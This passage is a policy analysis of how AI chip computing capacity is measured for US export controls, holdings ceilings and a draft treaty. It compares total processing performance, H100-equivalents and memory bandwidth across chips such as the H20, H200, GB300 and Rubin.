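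The RTX 4090D is the equivalent among gaming cards. By Nvidia's specifications, the standard RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300. The 4090D has about a tenth fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700, 2% below the threshold. PC Gamer quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, as saying of chips redesigned around a particular line to enable AI that she was "going to control it the very next day."

The same article shows that two performance units are easy to confuse. It originally reported that the 4090D and the H20, at 73.5 and 74 TFLOP/s, would exceed an export limit of 70 "weighted TeraFLOPS". That limit applies to whole systems and is measured in adjusted peak performance, the 64-bit formula from 2006. PC Gamer corrected the article after hearing from Nvidia.

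Performance density is of little use in a holdings ceiling. Densities don't add up across chips, and a total already includes the small chips that the density measure was meant to catch. Density could still help decide which chips count toward the ceiling, if the drafter wants to exclude old hardware without excluding small new chips.

### CPUs near the threshold

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose processor in every server and PC. BIS didn't name CPUs among its examples of chips under 3A090, but the entry covers any chip with a digital processing unit that reaches the thresholds. In a later analysis of more than 900 products, CSET found 13 Intel Xeon server CPUs that appeared to fall in the license-exception range. Three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy CPU appeared to need a full license. So did Tesla's D1, which CSET groups with CPUs although Tesla designed it for training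 AI.

CPUs have reached these levels because their designers now build matrix-multiplication units into each core. A server normally passes AI work from its CPU to an accelerator, but moving the data takes time and the software is harder to write. Some inference work is easier to keep on the CPU, particularly when GPUs are scarce. Alibaba Cloud has advertised Xeons as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models.

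Rating a CPU takes an extra step because makers rarely publish a peak AI rate. CSET multiplies the operations each core can do per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. Intel's Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, each capable of 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. At its guaranteed base speed of 2.0 GHz, that makes 524 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 4,200. With all cores at their boost speed of 3.2 GHz, the TPP is about 6,700, so the choice of clock speed determines whether the chip falls above or below the 4,800 threshold. CSET uses the boost speed where it can, consistent with the rule's requirement to use the theoretical maximum, but says that BIS has not yet settled which speed to use.

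A few CPUs over the threshold are a nuisance for Intel and its customers under an export rule, but they could seriously distort a holdings total. A cloud company with 100,000 of these Xeons, most of them running websites and databases, would have the same TPP on paper as a company with 42,000 H100s. The drafter could exclude CPUs by name, but CSET's argument about export controls would apply here too, because a holder could run finished models on uncounted CPUs and free its accelerators for training. The drafter could instead set a higher threshold for CPUs. The US did something similar in 2002, when the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, eased exports of general-purpose microprocessors by raising the relevant limit from 6,500 to 12,000 in the units of the time. An exemption or a higher threshold seems better than counting every CPU, provided that the rule defines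 a CPU tightly enough that nobody can sell an accelerator as one.

### TPP in a total

BIS explained in 2023 that exporters rate a single chip under 3A090. But CSET says the regulations define an integrated circuit so broadly that exporters must rate several chips as one if they are mounted on the same circuit board. This stops a maker from splitting a powerful processor into parts that each fall below the threshold.

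BIS has since begun adding up TPP on a larger scale. Under an August 2026 version of US regulations republished by CustomsMobile, license applicants were to add up the TPP of every chip in each item they wanted to export. The now-rescinded January 2025 rule also set country allocations in TPP, according to BIS guidance.

The closest rule in force to a TPP cap is the remote-access rule of November 2026. Until then, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power didn't fall under the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power, defined as more than 12,000,000 TPP, to companies from China or the other covered countries. The limit also applies to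 the combined total of data centers that share work over a network. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the aim as keeping such companies from getting enough computing power to train or run advanced models. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on both the threshold and the way BIS aggregates sites, so either may change.

Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips that fit under the limit. The other columns show how much arithmetic those chips could do, in thousands of TFLOP/s.

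| Chip | Chips within 12,000,000 TPP (approx.) | 16-bit total | 8-bit total | 4-bit total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 5,070 | 750 | 1,500 | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 758 | 750 | 1,500 | – |
| Nvidia GB300 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 86 | 343 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

TPP works as a unit of arithmetic for the H20 and H100, because equal TPP means equal arithmetic even though the chips differ almost sevenfold in performance. For the GB300 and Rubin, whether equal TPP means equal arithmetic depends on the number format. A holder who fills the limit with GB300s gets a third less 8-bit arithmetic than one who chooses H100s, but also gets fast 4-bit arithmetic, which it may or may not be able to use.

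A rack of 72 Rubins is within the limit, with a TPP of about 10 million when calculated from the dense rate. Using Nvidia's sparse "inference" rate would raise that to 14.4 million and put the rack over the limit.

TPP avoids several of the problems with counting chips. The total is the same whether an inspector counts dies, packages or boards, and a holder gains nothing by replacing ten weak chips with one strong chip of the same combined rating. But TPP leaves out memory and link speed, so buyers under a TPP ceiling would look for chips with the most memory and the fastest links per unit of TPP. The H20 would become attractive outside China, since 5,070 H20s have about the same total TPP as 758 H100s but about eight times the memory bandwidth. Anyone capping inference capacity would therefore need another unit, or a second limit alongside TPP.

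An inspector can't determine a chip's TPP by looking at it. A published rating is enough for a known model, but even the factory may not know the TPP of an unfamiliar chip. CSET says that foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, lack the technology to work out TPP from the design files they receive. BIS has therefore given them physical signs to look for. The 2023 rule requires a foundry to investigate further if a design will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside most AI chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a later test that requires a packaged chip to have no such memory and fewer than 35 billion transistors in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029. Signs like these could alert an inspector to an undeclared accelerator, but they are too crude to rate one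 or to distinguish an H100's die from an H20's.

Chipmakers can cut down a chip in software or in hardware. Intel disabled a set of AI-related instructions on its 2021 desktop CPUs first in microcode, a kind of built-in software, and later in the hardware itself. A software restriction might be reversible, and a holder who reversed it on thousands of chips could multiply their real capacity without changing the declared total. Under a TPP ceiling, a cut-down chip should therefore get the lower rating only if its maker has permanently disabled the hardware.

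For a ceiling on arithmetic, the highest-value rule is probably better than fixing one format, such as dense 8-bit floating point, and ignoring the rest. Fixing that format would make TPP more predictable, and would have kept the GB300 at 40,000. But designers could then build a chip that was slow at 8 bits and fast at 4, and it would count for very little. The highest-value rule closes that loophole, though it sometimes counts speed that holders can't use.

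## Converting chips to H100-equivalents

A limit of 12,000,000 TPP is precise but hard to picture, so analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's performance by that of one Nvidia H100 and add up the results. The TPP limit above converts to about 758 H100s. The result depends on which measure is used. A GB300 is worth 2.4 H100s by memory bandwidth, 2.5 by 16-bit speed, 3.5 by memory capacity and 3.8 by TPP. A ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents with no measure specified could therefore allow anywhere from 26,000 to 42,000 GB300s.

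US officials have approved real exports in equally loose terms. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorizes G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, but doesn't name a measure. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) takes the phrase to mean equivalent computing power for each company, which still leaves the number format unspecified. If G42 wanted H200s instead, it could buy about 88,000 by 8-bit speed or 133,000 by TPP. The licenses may be more specific.

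### Three conversions

Epoch AI has changed its definition of an H100-equivalent. In *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*, You and Owen (2024) divided each chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 TFLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* now divides dense 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s, on the grounds that developers widely use 8-bit formats for inference and major labs also train with them. If a chip is faster in a longer format, or has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the longer format's speed. It ignores 4-bit speed.

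The change made no difference for most chips because, like the H100, they are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Google's older TPU v4 performs 275 trillion operations per second in either format, so its rating fell from 0.28 H100-equivalents under the 2024 definition to 0.14 under the current one.

A third option is to divide a chip's TPP by the H100's 15,824, which brings 4-bit speed back in.

| Chip | By 16-bit speed | By 8-bit speed | By TPP |
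|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Google Ironwood | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.04 | 8.84 | 8.85 |

Dividing the GB300's 8-bit rating of 5,000 TFLOP/s by the H100's 1,979 gives 2.53 H100-equivalents. Dividing its TPP of 60,000 by the H100's 15,824 gives 3.79. The whole difference comes from the GB300's faster 4-bit mode. A company that replaced 10,000 GB200s with the same number of GB300s would report no growth in H100-equivalents under Epoch AI's current definition and 50% growth under a TPP definition.

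The choice between TPP and 8-bit speed can reverse a comparison between chips. Epoch AI uses TPP instead of 8-bit speed to estimate performance per dollar. By that measure, in late 2025 a GB300 gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and a GB200 gave 1.76 times as much. With 8-bit speed, the GB200's figure stays the same, but the newer GB300's falls to about 1.55, below the GB200's.

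The arithmetic precision used to convert chips also affects comparisons of national totals. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, compares the AI computing power that the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. The estimated US gain is 21 times China's if Nvidia's Blackwell chips are counted at their 8-bit speed and 49 times China's if they are counted at their 4-bit speed. IFP prefers the lower figure for most purposes because it found no evidence, as of December 2025, that developers were using 4-bit arithmetic at scale to train large models.

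8-bit speed seems reasonable for describing what labs can do now. TPP is safer for a cap because it also accounts for chips that are fast only at 4 bits. The 16-bit conversion is the weakest of the three for new hardware such as Rubin.

### Chips with uncertain specifications

All of these conversions need a reliable rating, but some makers publish very little about their chips. For example, the available figures for the Siyuan 590, the main AI chip of the Beijing company Cambricon, vary widely.

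| Reported figure | H100's figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 | 0.26 |
| 345 TFLOP/s at 16 bits | 989 | 0.35 |
| TPP of 4,493 | 15,824 | 0.28 |

These figures are inconsistent. Multiplying the 8-bit speed by 8 gives a TPP of 4,096, and multiplying the 16-bit speed by 16 gives 5,520, but the reported TPP is 4,493. According to Epoch AI, the 8-bit figure comes from a press article, the 16-bit figure from a photographed slide said to be from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder, and the TPP from a report by the research firm Bernstein. Epoch AI uses 0.26 as its central estimate and acknowledges that the evidence is weak.

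Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of these chips in 2025. That count converts to between 29,000 and 38,000 H100-equivalents, depending on which source's performance figure is used. If a rule covered only chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, the choice of source would also determine whether the chips counted at all, because only the 16-bit figure meets that threshold. The rule could use the highest credible figure until the holder lets inspectors test a chip, which would give holders whose chips are slower than that figure a reason to allow testing.

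Huawei's output is larger, but both its chip counts and chip speeds are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the company produced 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000, based on a simulation that repeatedly drew counts and speeds from plausible ranges. Published 16-bit speeds for the older Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s. For the 910C, Epoch AI used 780 to 800 TFLOP/s, slightly above the 752 in the reference table. It found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so it assumed twice the 16-bit speed.

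If an inspector counted every chip, that would settle most of the uncertainty about the 910C, because its speed range is narrow. The 910B total would still be uncertain. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei made 200,000 910Bs in 2025, and even if a count confirmed exactly that number, they could be equivalent to anywhere from 57,000 to 81,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's interval is also narrower than the disagreement among the sources. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 Ascends would equal only about 160,000 H100-equivalents even if every chip were a 910C. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimates, although the SemiAnalysis projection that Epoch AI relies on is itself about 800,000. Half of that, 400,000 chips, would be at most about 320,000 H100-equivalents, again counting every chip as a 910C. Both totals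 are well below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, which depends on its judgment that SemiAnalysis is the better source.

Some published totals in H100-equivalents are estimated from a data center's power use or cooling equipment instead of a chip count. For part of their estimate of Google's holdings, You and Owen took a report that its TPU data centers drew more than 1 GW, assumed that the whole fleet was as energy-efficient as the TPU v4, and got about 650,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, using satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment and company disclosures. Estimates like these can help find an undeclared site, but they aren't precise enough to show that a holder is slightly over a ceiling.

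### A treaty definition of 16 H100-equivalents

The most developed legal definition of the unit is in a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines an H100-equivalent as the computing capacity of one H100 SXM, the server version of the chip. It gives that capacity as 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, "or" a TPP of 15,824.

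The draft uses the unit to define a "covered chip cluster", which each country would have to place in a declared facility open to monitoring. A cluster is covered if its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The draft sets these limits at a total TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three H100 servers in one building are covered even if no cable connects them, because they contain 24 chips.

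The number 16 follows from the draft's limits on training. Countries would have to report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and ban any above 10<sup>24</sup>. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. They expect inspectors to find data centers with 10,000 chips fairly easily but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

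The memory limit is meant to stop people from splitting an illegal training run among many small sites. When the links between sites are slow, each site usually keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges updates only occasionally, so the site's memory limits the size of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, to store the parameter, its gradient and some running averages. At that rate, 1,280 GB can hold at most an 80-billion-parameter model.

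The table shows how many chips of each type a site could hold without becoming a covered cluster.

| Chip | Within the TPP limit | Within the memory limit | Within both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 45 to 61 | 16 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
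| AMD MI325X | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Memory is the tighter limit for most of these chips. Without the memory limit, a site could keep 106 H20s, with about 10,000 GB of memory in total, outside monitoring. The memory limit also makes some disagreements about ratings irrelevant. For example, the Siyuan 590 has 80 GB of memory, so the limit is 16 chips whichever of its conflicting reported speeds is right.

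A drafter should avoid copying the "or" between the two ratings. It does no harm for an H100, which meets both exactly, but it would let a site hold three Rubins based on their 16-bit speed when their TPP allows only one. Three Rubins running at half their peak 4-bit speed could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about seven months instead of two years, if developers learn to train large models in 4 bits. The definition of a cluster refers to "the sum of per-chip TPP", which suggests that Scher and colleagues intended the stricter reading.

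They also took the TPP formula from US export rules without the accompanying instruction to use the number format that gives the highest result. Adding that instruction would count an H100 at its slightly higher 8-bit figure of 15,832, so 16 of them would total 253,312 and exceed the limit by 128. To avoid this, the text should state that an H100 counts as one H100-equivalent.

The draft also uses 15,824 for two different quantities, the TPP of one H100 (989 × 16 bits) and the combined speed of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s (989 × 16 chips). A reader who confused them would be wrong by a factor of 16.

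Even so, writing the constants into the text is clearly better than writing "equivalent to 16 H100s". Nvidia sells the H100 in several versions, and the plug-in card is about a quarter slower than the server module at 16 bits. Nvidia also revises its specifications, as it did with Rubin's memory bandwidth. With fixed constants, the limit doesn't depend on the version chosen or on later revisions, and a country that can't buy an H100 can still work out whether it complies. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits. A kiloton was originally the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, but it is now similarly defined as a fixed amount of energy.

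The constants define only the H100's side of the ratio. Someone still has to rate every other chip, including those whose makers publish no specifications, and the draft has no list of ratings or rule for choosing between conflicting sources. It leaves a more precise definition of "AI chip" to an annex. Much of this work would presumably fall to the treaty's technical body, which could propose new definitions and, in urgent cases, could itself change the size at which a cluster is covered.

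A holdings ceiling could use the same form. A ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a total TPP of 1,582,400,000, plus 8,000,000 GB of memory if the drafter also wanted a memory limit.

### Choosing a reference chip

Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because people find a familiar chip easier to think about than a number of operations per second. Others use different chips. IFP measures national totals against the B300, the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 systems. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that Huawei can make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, "in terms of TPP".

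If the measure stays the same, changing the reference chip only changes the scale. Huawei's 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 become about 210,000 GB300-equivalents when measured by 8-bit speed, and its share of the world total doesn't change. The CNAS figure is the same in H100-equivalents as in H200-equivalents, because the two chips have identical TPPs. It would differ if CNAS had used memory capacity, since the H200 has 76% more.

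The reference chip does limit which measures can be used. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so a GB300's 4-bit speed can't be divided by an H100's. An analyst can divide by the H100's 8-bit speed instead, which makes a GB300 count as 7.6 H100s, but that choice is a judgment about how people use the two chips. Comparing the chips' TPP avoids the problem because each chip has a single TPP. A drafter should also choose a reference chip with published dense ratings and name the exact version.

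The H100 is already disappearing from the market. Epoch AI's data combine it with the H200, and the two chips' share of spending on the AI chips it tracked fell from about 70% in the third quarter of 2024 to 1% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia received permission in late 2025 to sell H200s to China but not H100s, which Epoch AI took as a possible sign that the H100 was out of production or no longer mattered.

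The end of H100 production changes very little for a unit based on fixed ratings. In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave figures for Broadcom's TPU shipments and Huawei's Horinger site in H100-equivalents, although neither figure involved any H100s. But the familiarity that made the unit attractive will fade. A negotiator in 2030 may have no better sense of what an H100 can do than of what a TPP of 15,824 means, and will no longer be able to tell whom a limit affects from the $500,000 price of 16 H100s.

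New chip designs could be a more serious problem. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an operation is becoming an inconsistent unit because chips increasingly differ in their number formats and the basic steps they perform. If that continues, a future chip's rating in H100-equivalents could be calculated correctly but be a poor guide to how many H100s it would take to do the same work.

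A unit based on delivered throughput, unlike a rated unit, requires a working H100. To measure how many H100s a new chip replaces on a task, a tester has to run that task on an H100 with up-to-date software. This is still easy, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 among the chips it benchmarks daily. It will become harder as owners scrap their H100s and programmers stop supporting them. Parties who want to use measured performance should agree on the tests and record the H100's results while they can still run them.

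## Memory bandwidth and delivered inference throughput

An H100 and an H200 count equally under a TPP ceiling, although the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. The difference hardly matters for training but can matter a great deal for inference. A drafter who wants to limit inference could cap memory bandwidth, which is on the datasheet, or delivered throughput, which someone has to measure or model.

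### Reading the model and doing the arithmetic

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 GB. The rack's chips can together read 576 TB/s, so reading the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The rack has to read them for every token it writes, but one reading serves every request in the batch, the set of requests it is handling at once. It must also read each request's cache, the stored intermediate results that save the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token. For a conversation of about 8,500 tokens, the cache is roughly 0.28 GB.

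The table uses Epoch AI's figures to give the time each step takes per token, at the chips' full rated speeds.

| Requests in the batch | Reading parameters | Reading caches | Arithmetic | Output of the whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 ms | 0.05 ms | 0.03 ms | 109,000 tokens/s |
| 1,000 | 0.87 ms | 0.48 ms | 0.30 ms | 740,000 tokens/s |

With 100 requests, reading takes about 30 times as long as arithmetic. With 1,000, it takes 4.5 times as long, and output is almost seven times higher because more users share each reading of the parameters. A larger batch wouldn't make arithmetic the bottleneck when writing output, since each extra request adds more reading than arithmetic. Very small batches need only some of the parameters. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of them for any one token, so a single request needs about 16 GB, but reading those still takes roughly 90 times as long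 as the arithmetic.

Prompts are different because the rack can process all 8,000 tokens of a prompt together. This takes about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per request, and the rack reads the parameters only once for the whole batch. Operators therefore process new prompts while the arithmetic units would otherwise be waiting for memory. For requests with 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer, Epoch AI finds that memory limits the rack up to about 870 simultaneous requests and arithmetic limits it beyond that. (The crossover would be nearer 1,100 with the arithmetic times in the table, which are lower than those in Epoch AI's final formula.) The crossover falls to 130 with 25,000-token prompts.

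Long prompts make arithmetic matter more only when the chips have to process them from scratch. An AI agent sends almost the same long context at every step of its task. SemiAnalysis notes that, in tests that replay real coding sessions, the system serves most of each request from its cache. Caching reduces the arithmetic needed but increases the demand on memory.

Rated bandwidth overstates what chips achieve. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated bandwidth. The 30% figure also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data with each other, which the model doesn't treat separately. Bandwidth is an especially poor guide at very high speeds for a single user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that an eight-chip B200 server has enough bandwidth to generate 3,047 tokens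 per second for one user of the model GLM-5. GPUs fall far short of that because they lose time starting and synchronizing many small programs.

### The H20

The H20 is far slower than an H100 at arithmetic but has somewhat more memory and bandwidth, so how the two compare depends on the workload. Suppose a pair of linked H20s and a pair of linked H100s each run Llama 3.3 70B, with its parameters stored in 8 bits (70 GB) and a cache of about 2.8 GB for each conversation. The memory left after loading the parameters determines how many conversations fit. The figures in the table are for chips running at their full rated speed, so real output would be lower.

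| Pair of chips | Conversations that fit | Output if prompts are already cached | Output with 8,000 new prompt tokens per 1,000 written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 43 | 1,810 tokens/s | 470 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 | 1,350 tokens/s | 1,350 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 76 | 2,590 tokens/s | 2,590 tokens/s |

When prompts are already cached, the H20s generate a third more output than the H100s. When every prompt is new, they generate only about a third as much as the H100s because their arithmetic is slow. An H20 is worth between 0.35 and 1.35 H100s in this example, while its TPP implies 0.15 H100s and its memory bandwidth implies 1.19. Bandwidth is the better guide for agents that reuse their context, but neither measure is a good guide for a service that processes many new documents.

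On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell H20s to China. In a securities filing the following week, Nvidia said the requirement also covered other chips achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments.

The government notified Nvidia directly and didn't publish a rule, so the H20's own specifications were the only public guide to the threshold. Anyone designing another chip for China could look up the H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s but couldn't work out what counted as a "combination", so a ceiling would need to state its limits in numbers. The administration later said it would approve H20 sales. By December 2025, according to IFP, it had done so only in limited quantities, and Chinese regulators had banned imports of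 the chip.

### The H100 and H200

The H100 and H200 contain the same processor die, as IFP explains, but the H100 has five stacks of memory and the H200 has six of a newer type. Comparing their output is therefore close to a controlled experiment on the effect of memory.

The H200's advantage over the H100 varies a lot between tasks. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, gives the H200 up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which is also the ratio in the table above. Amazon's guidance for cloud customers, reproduced in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), puts the advantage at only about 9%. If the pairs in the table stored the parameters in 16 bits, the parameters would fill 140 of the H100s' 160 GB. That would leave room for seven conversations, compared with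 fifty on the H200s, so the H200s would generate nearly six times as much text.

For the largest models, there may be no throughput ratio between H200s and H100s. Wing calculates that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 GB of memory at 16 bits, which fits on eight H200s but not on eight H100s.

The bandwidth ratio of 1.43 is a reasonable compromise between these results and, unlike them, doesn't change with the task. But it leaves out memory capacity. The GB300 has the same bandwidth as the GB200, but 50% more memory and 50% more 4-bit speed. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* finds that the GB300 has up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput per chip on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, because the GB200s have too little memory left for a large batch. On GLM 5.3, which is less than half that size, SemiAnalysis measured 16,586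 tokens per second per GB300 and 14,234 per GB200, a difference of only 17%.

### The January 2026 rule

Since January 15, 2026, US export policy has set limits on both arithmetic and memory bandwidth. The rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China or Macau with a presumption of denial. Under the rule it reviews them case by case if the chip passes two tests:

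- its TPP is less than 21,000
- its "total DRAM bandwidth" is less than 6,500 GB/s

A chip over either limit still faces the presumption of denial, as do re-exports and exports from abroad. The rule lists the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples of chips that fall within both limits. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,920, which is 0.4% below the TPP limit.

The memory stacks beside an AI processor are made of DRAM, the ordinary type of memory chip. The definition adds up all bandwidth between the processor and DRAM, whether the memory is in the same package or elsewhere on the board, so a designer can't avoid the test by moving memory out of the package. This rule would be worth copying into a holdings ceiling. The definition leaves out bandwidth to memory that the processor reaches over its links to other chips, if the exporter has already counted that traffic as interconnect bandwidth.

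Passing both tests doesn't guarantee a license. The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and that the chips aren't for military use. It must describe the buyer's security and customer checks and list intended remote users from China and seven other places. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, though it may test a sample from the batch. Only TPP and DRAM bandwidth have limits. The laboratory requirement matters for a holdings ceiling because it means the government expects an outsider to be able to test a chip's bandwidth as well as look it up.

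The rule also limits how much of each product China can receive, but its explanation and legal text use different units. The explanation says that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the product shipped to customers for use in the United States. The legal text says that the aggregate TPP exported may not exceed 50% of the aggregate TPP shipped to those customers since the product went on sale in the United States. The two limits are equivalent for a single model because every unit has the same TPP.

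Limits on units and on TPP would differ if an exporter could pool several models. Suppose American customers had bought 500,000 A100s and 500,000 H200s. A pooled limit on units would let the exporter send China 500,000 chips, all of which could be H200s. A pooled limit on TPP would allow about 329,000 H200s. The text refers to "the same advanced computing commodities", which seems most naturally to mean a separate limit for each model, but a drafter should say so explicitly.

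The summary of the rule also restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the legal text has no such cutoff date. The limit is half of a chip's American sales, so it rises as those sales grow, but it would still be zero for a chip designed only for China.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates how many chips the limit allows. It starts from two million H200s sold worldwide and assumes that American customers bought 85% of them, roughly the US share of AI computing power outside China. The limit is half of that, or 850,000 chips. Adding the MI325X brings the total to about 890,000 H200-equivalents, measured by 8-bit speed. If the government licensed every eligible chip, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS prefers the lower figure because the government collects its 25% tariff only on the H200 and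 MI325X.

Even the lower figure is more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expects China to produce in 2026. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also uses a figure of 890,000. It concludes that exports on this scale would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 level, and its inference capacity by even more because of the H200's memory. These are estimates of what the rule permits, and actual sales could be far lower. When CNAS wrote, Chinese customs officials were reportedly telling agents that H200s couldn't enter the country.

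### Chips that keep data on the die

A DRAM test doesn't count SRAM, the memory built into the processor. SRAM is much faster than DRAM but takes up a lot of silicon, so chips have little of it. Groq and Cerebras have built inference chips around it. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists both companies' designs among the few that have seen real deployment, and OpenAI uses Cerebras for some of its inference.

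Groq's first chip had no DRAM. By its published specifications, it had 230 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 80 TB/s, and a TPP of 6,000. Without DRAM, it would have scored zero on the January rule's bandwidth test and passed, although its on-chip bandwidth was 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth. The arithmetic test still gives some protection against designs like this. *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), an article about inference chips on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts the Cerebras processor at 125,000 TFLOP/s. Even if only a tenth of that were dense 16-bit arithmetic, its TPP would be 200,000, far above the limit.

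Counting SRAM bandwidth too would raise the rating of every chip, including those that still have to fetch the model from DRAM, because every GPU also has fast memory on its die for the numbers it is about to multiply. And 80 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth is less useful than 80 TB/s of DRAM bandwidth, because a chip's SRAM holds so little data. Holding Llama 3.3 70B at 8 bits would take 305 of Groq's first chips.

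A more workable rule might count the bandwidth of whichever memory holds the model's parameters in normal use. That would be SRAM for the Groq chip and DRAM for an H100. More systems may fall between these two cases, however. According to Huxiu, Google enlarged the on-chip memory of its TPU 8i, and Nvidia, which has taken over Groq's technology, plans to combine Groq's chips with its Rubin GPUs. A combined system could hold some parameters in SRAM and others in DRAM.

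### Exceeding either limit or both

A rule with two limits must say whether exceeding one of them is enough to break it. The January 2026 rule disqualifies a chip that exceeds either limit, whereas the 2022 export rule, which the A800 and H800 escaped, applied only to chips that exceeded both. Nvidia's proposed B30A is reportedly half of a B300, which would give it a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s and a TPP of about 30,000. Its TPP would disqualify it under the 2026 rule, even though its bandwidth would be within the limit.

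The same choice arises for a whole stockpile. Suppose a ceiling allows the total TPP of 100,000 H100s (1,582,400,000) and their total DRAM bandwidth (335,000 TB/s). The table shows how many chips would fit within each limit if they were all of one type.

| Chip | Within the TPP limit | Within the bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 668,000 | 83,800 |
| Groq's first chip | 264,000 | No limit |
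| Huawei Ascend 910C | 132,000 | 105,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 100,000 | 69,800 |
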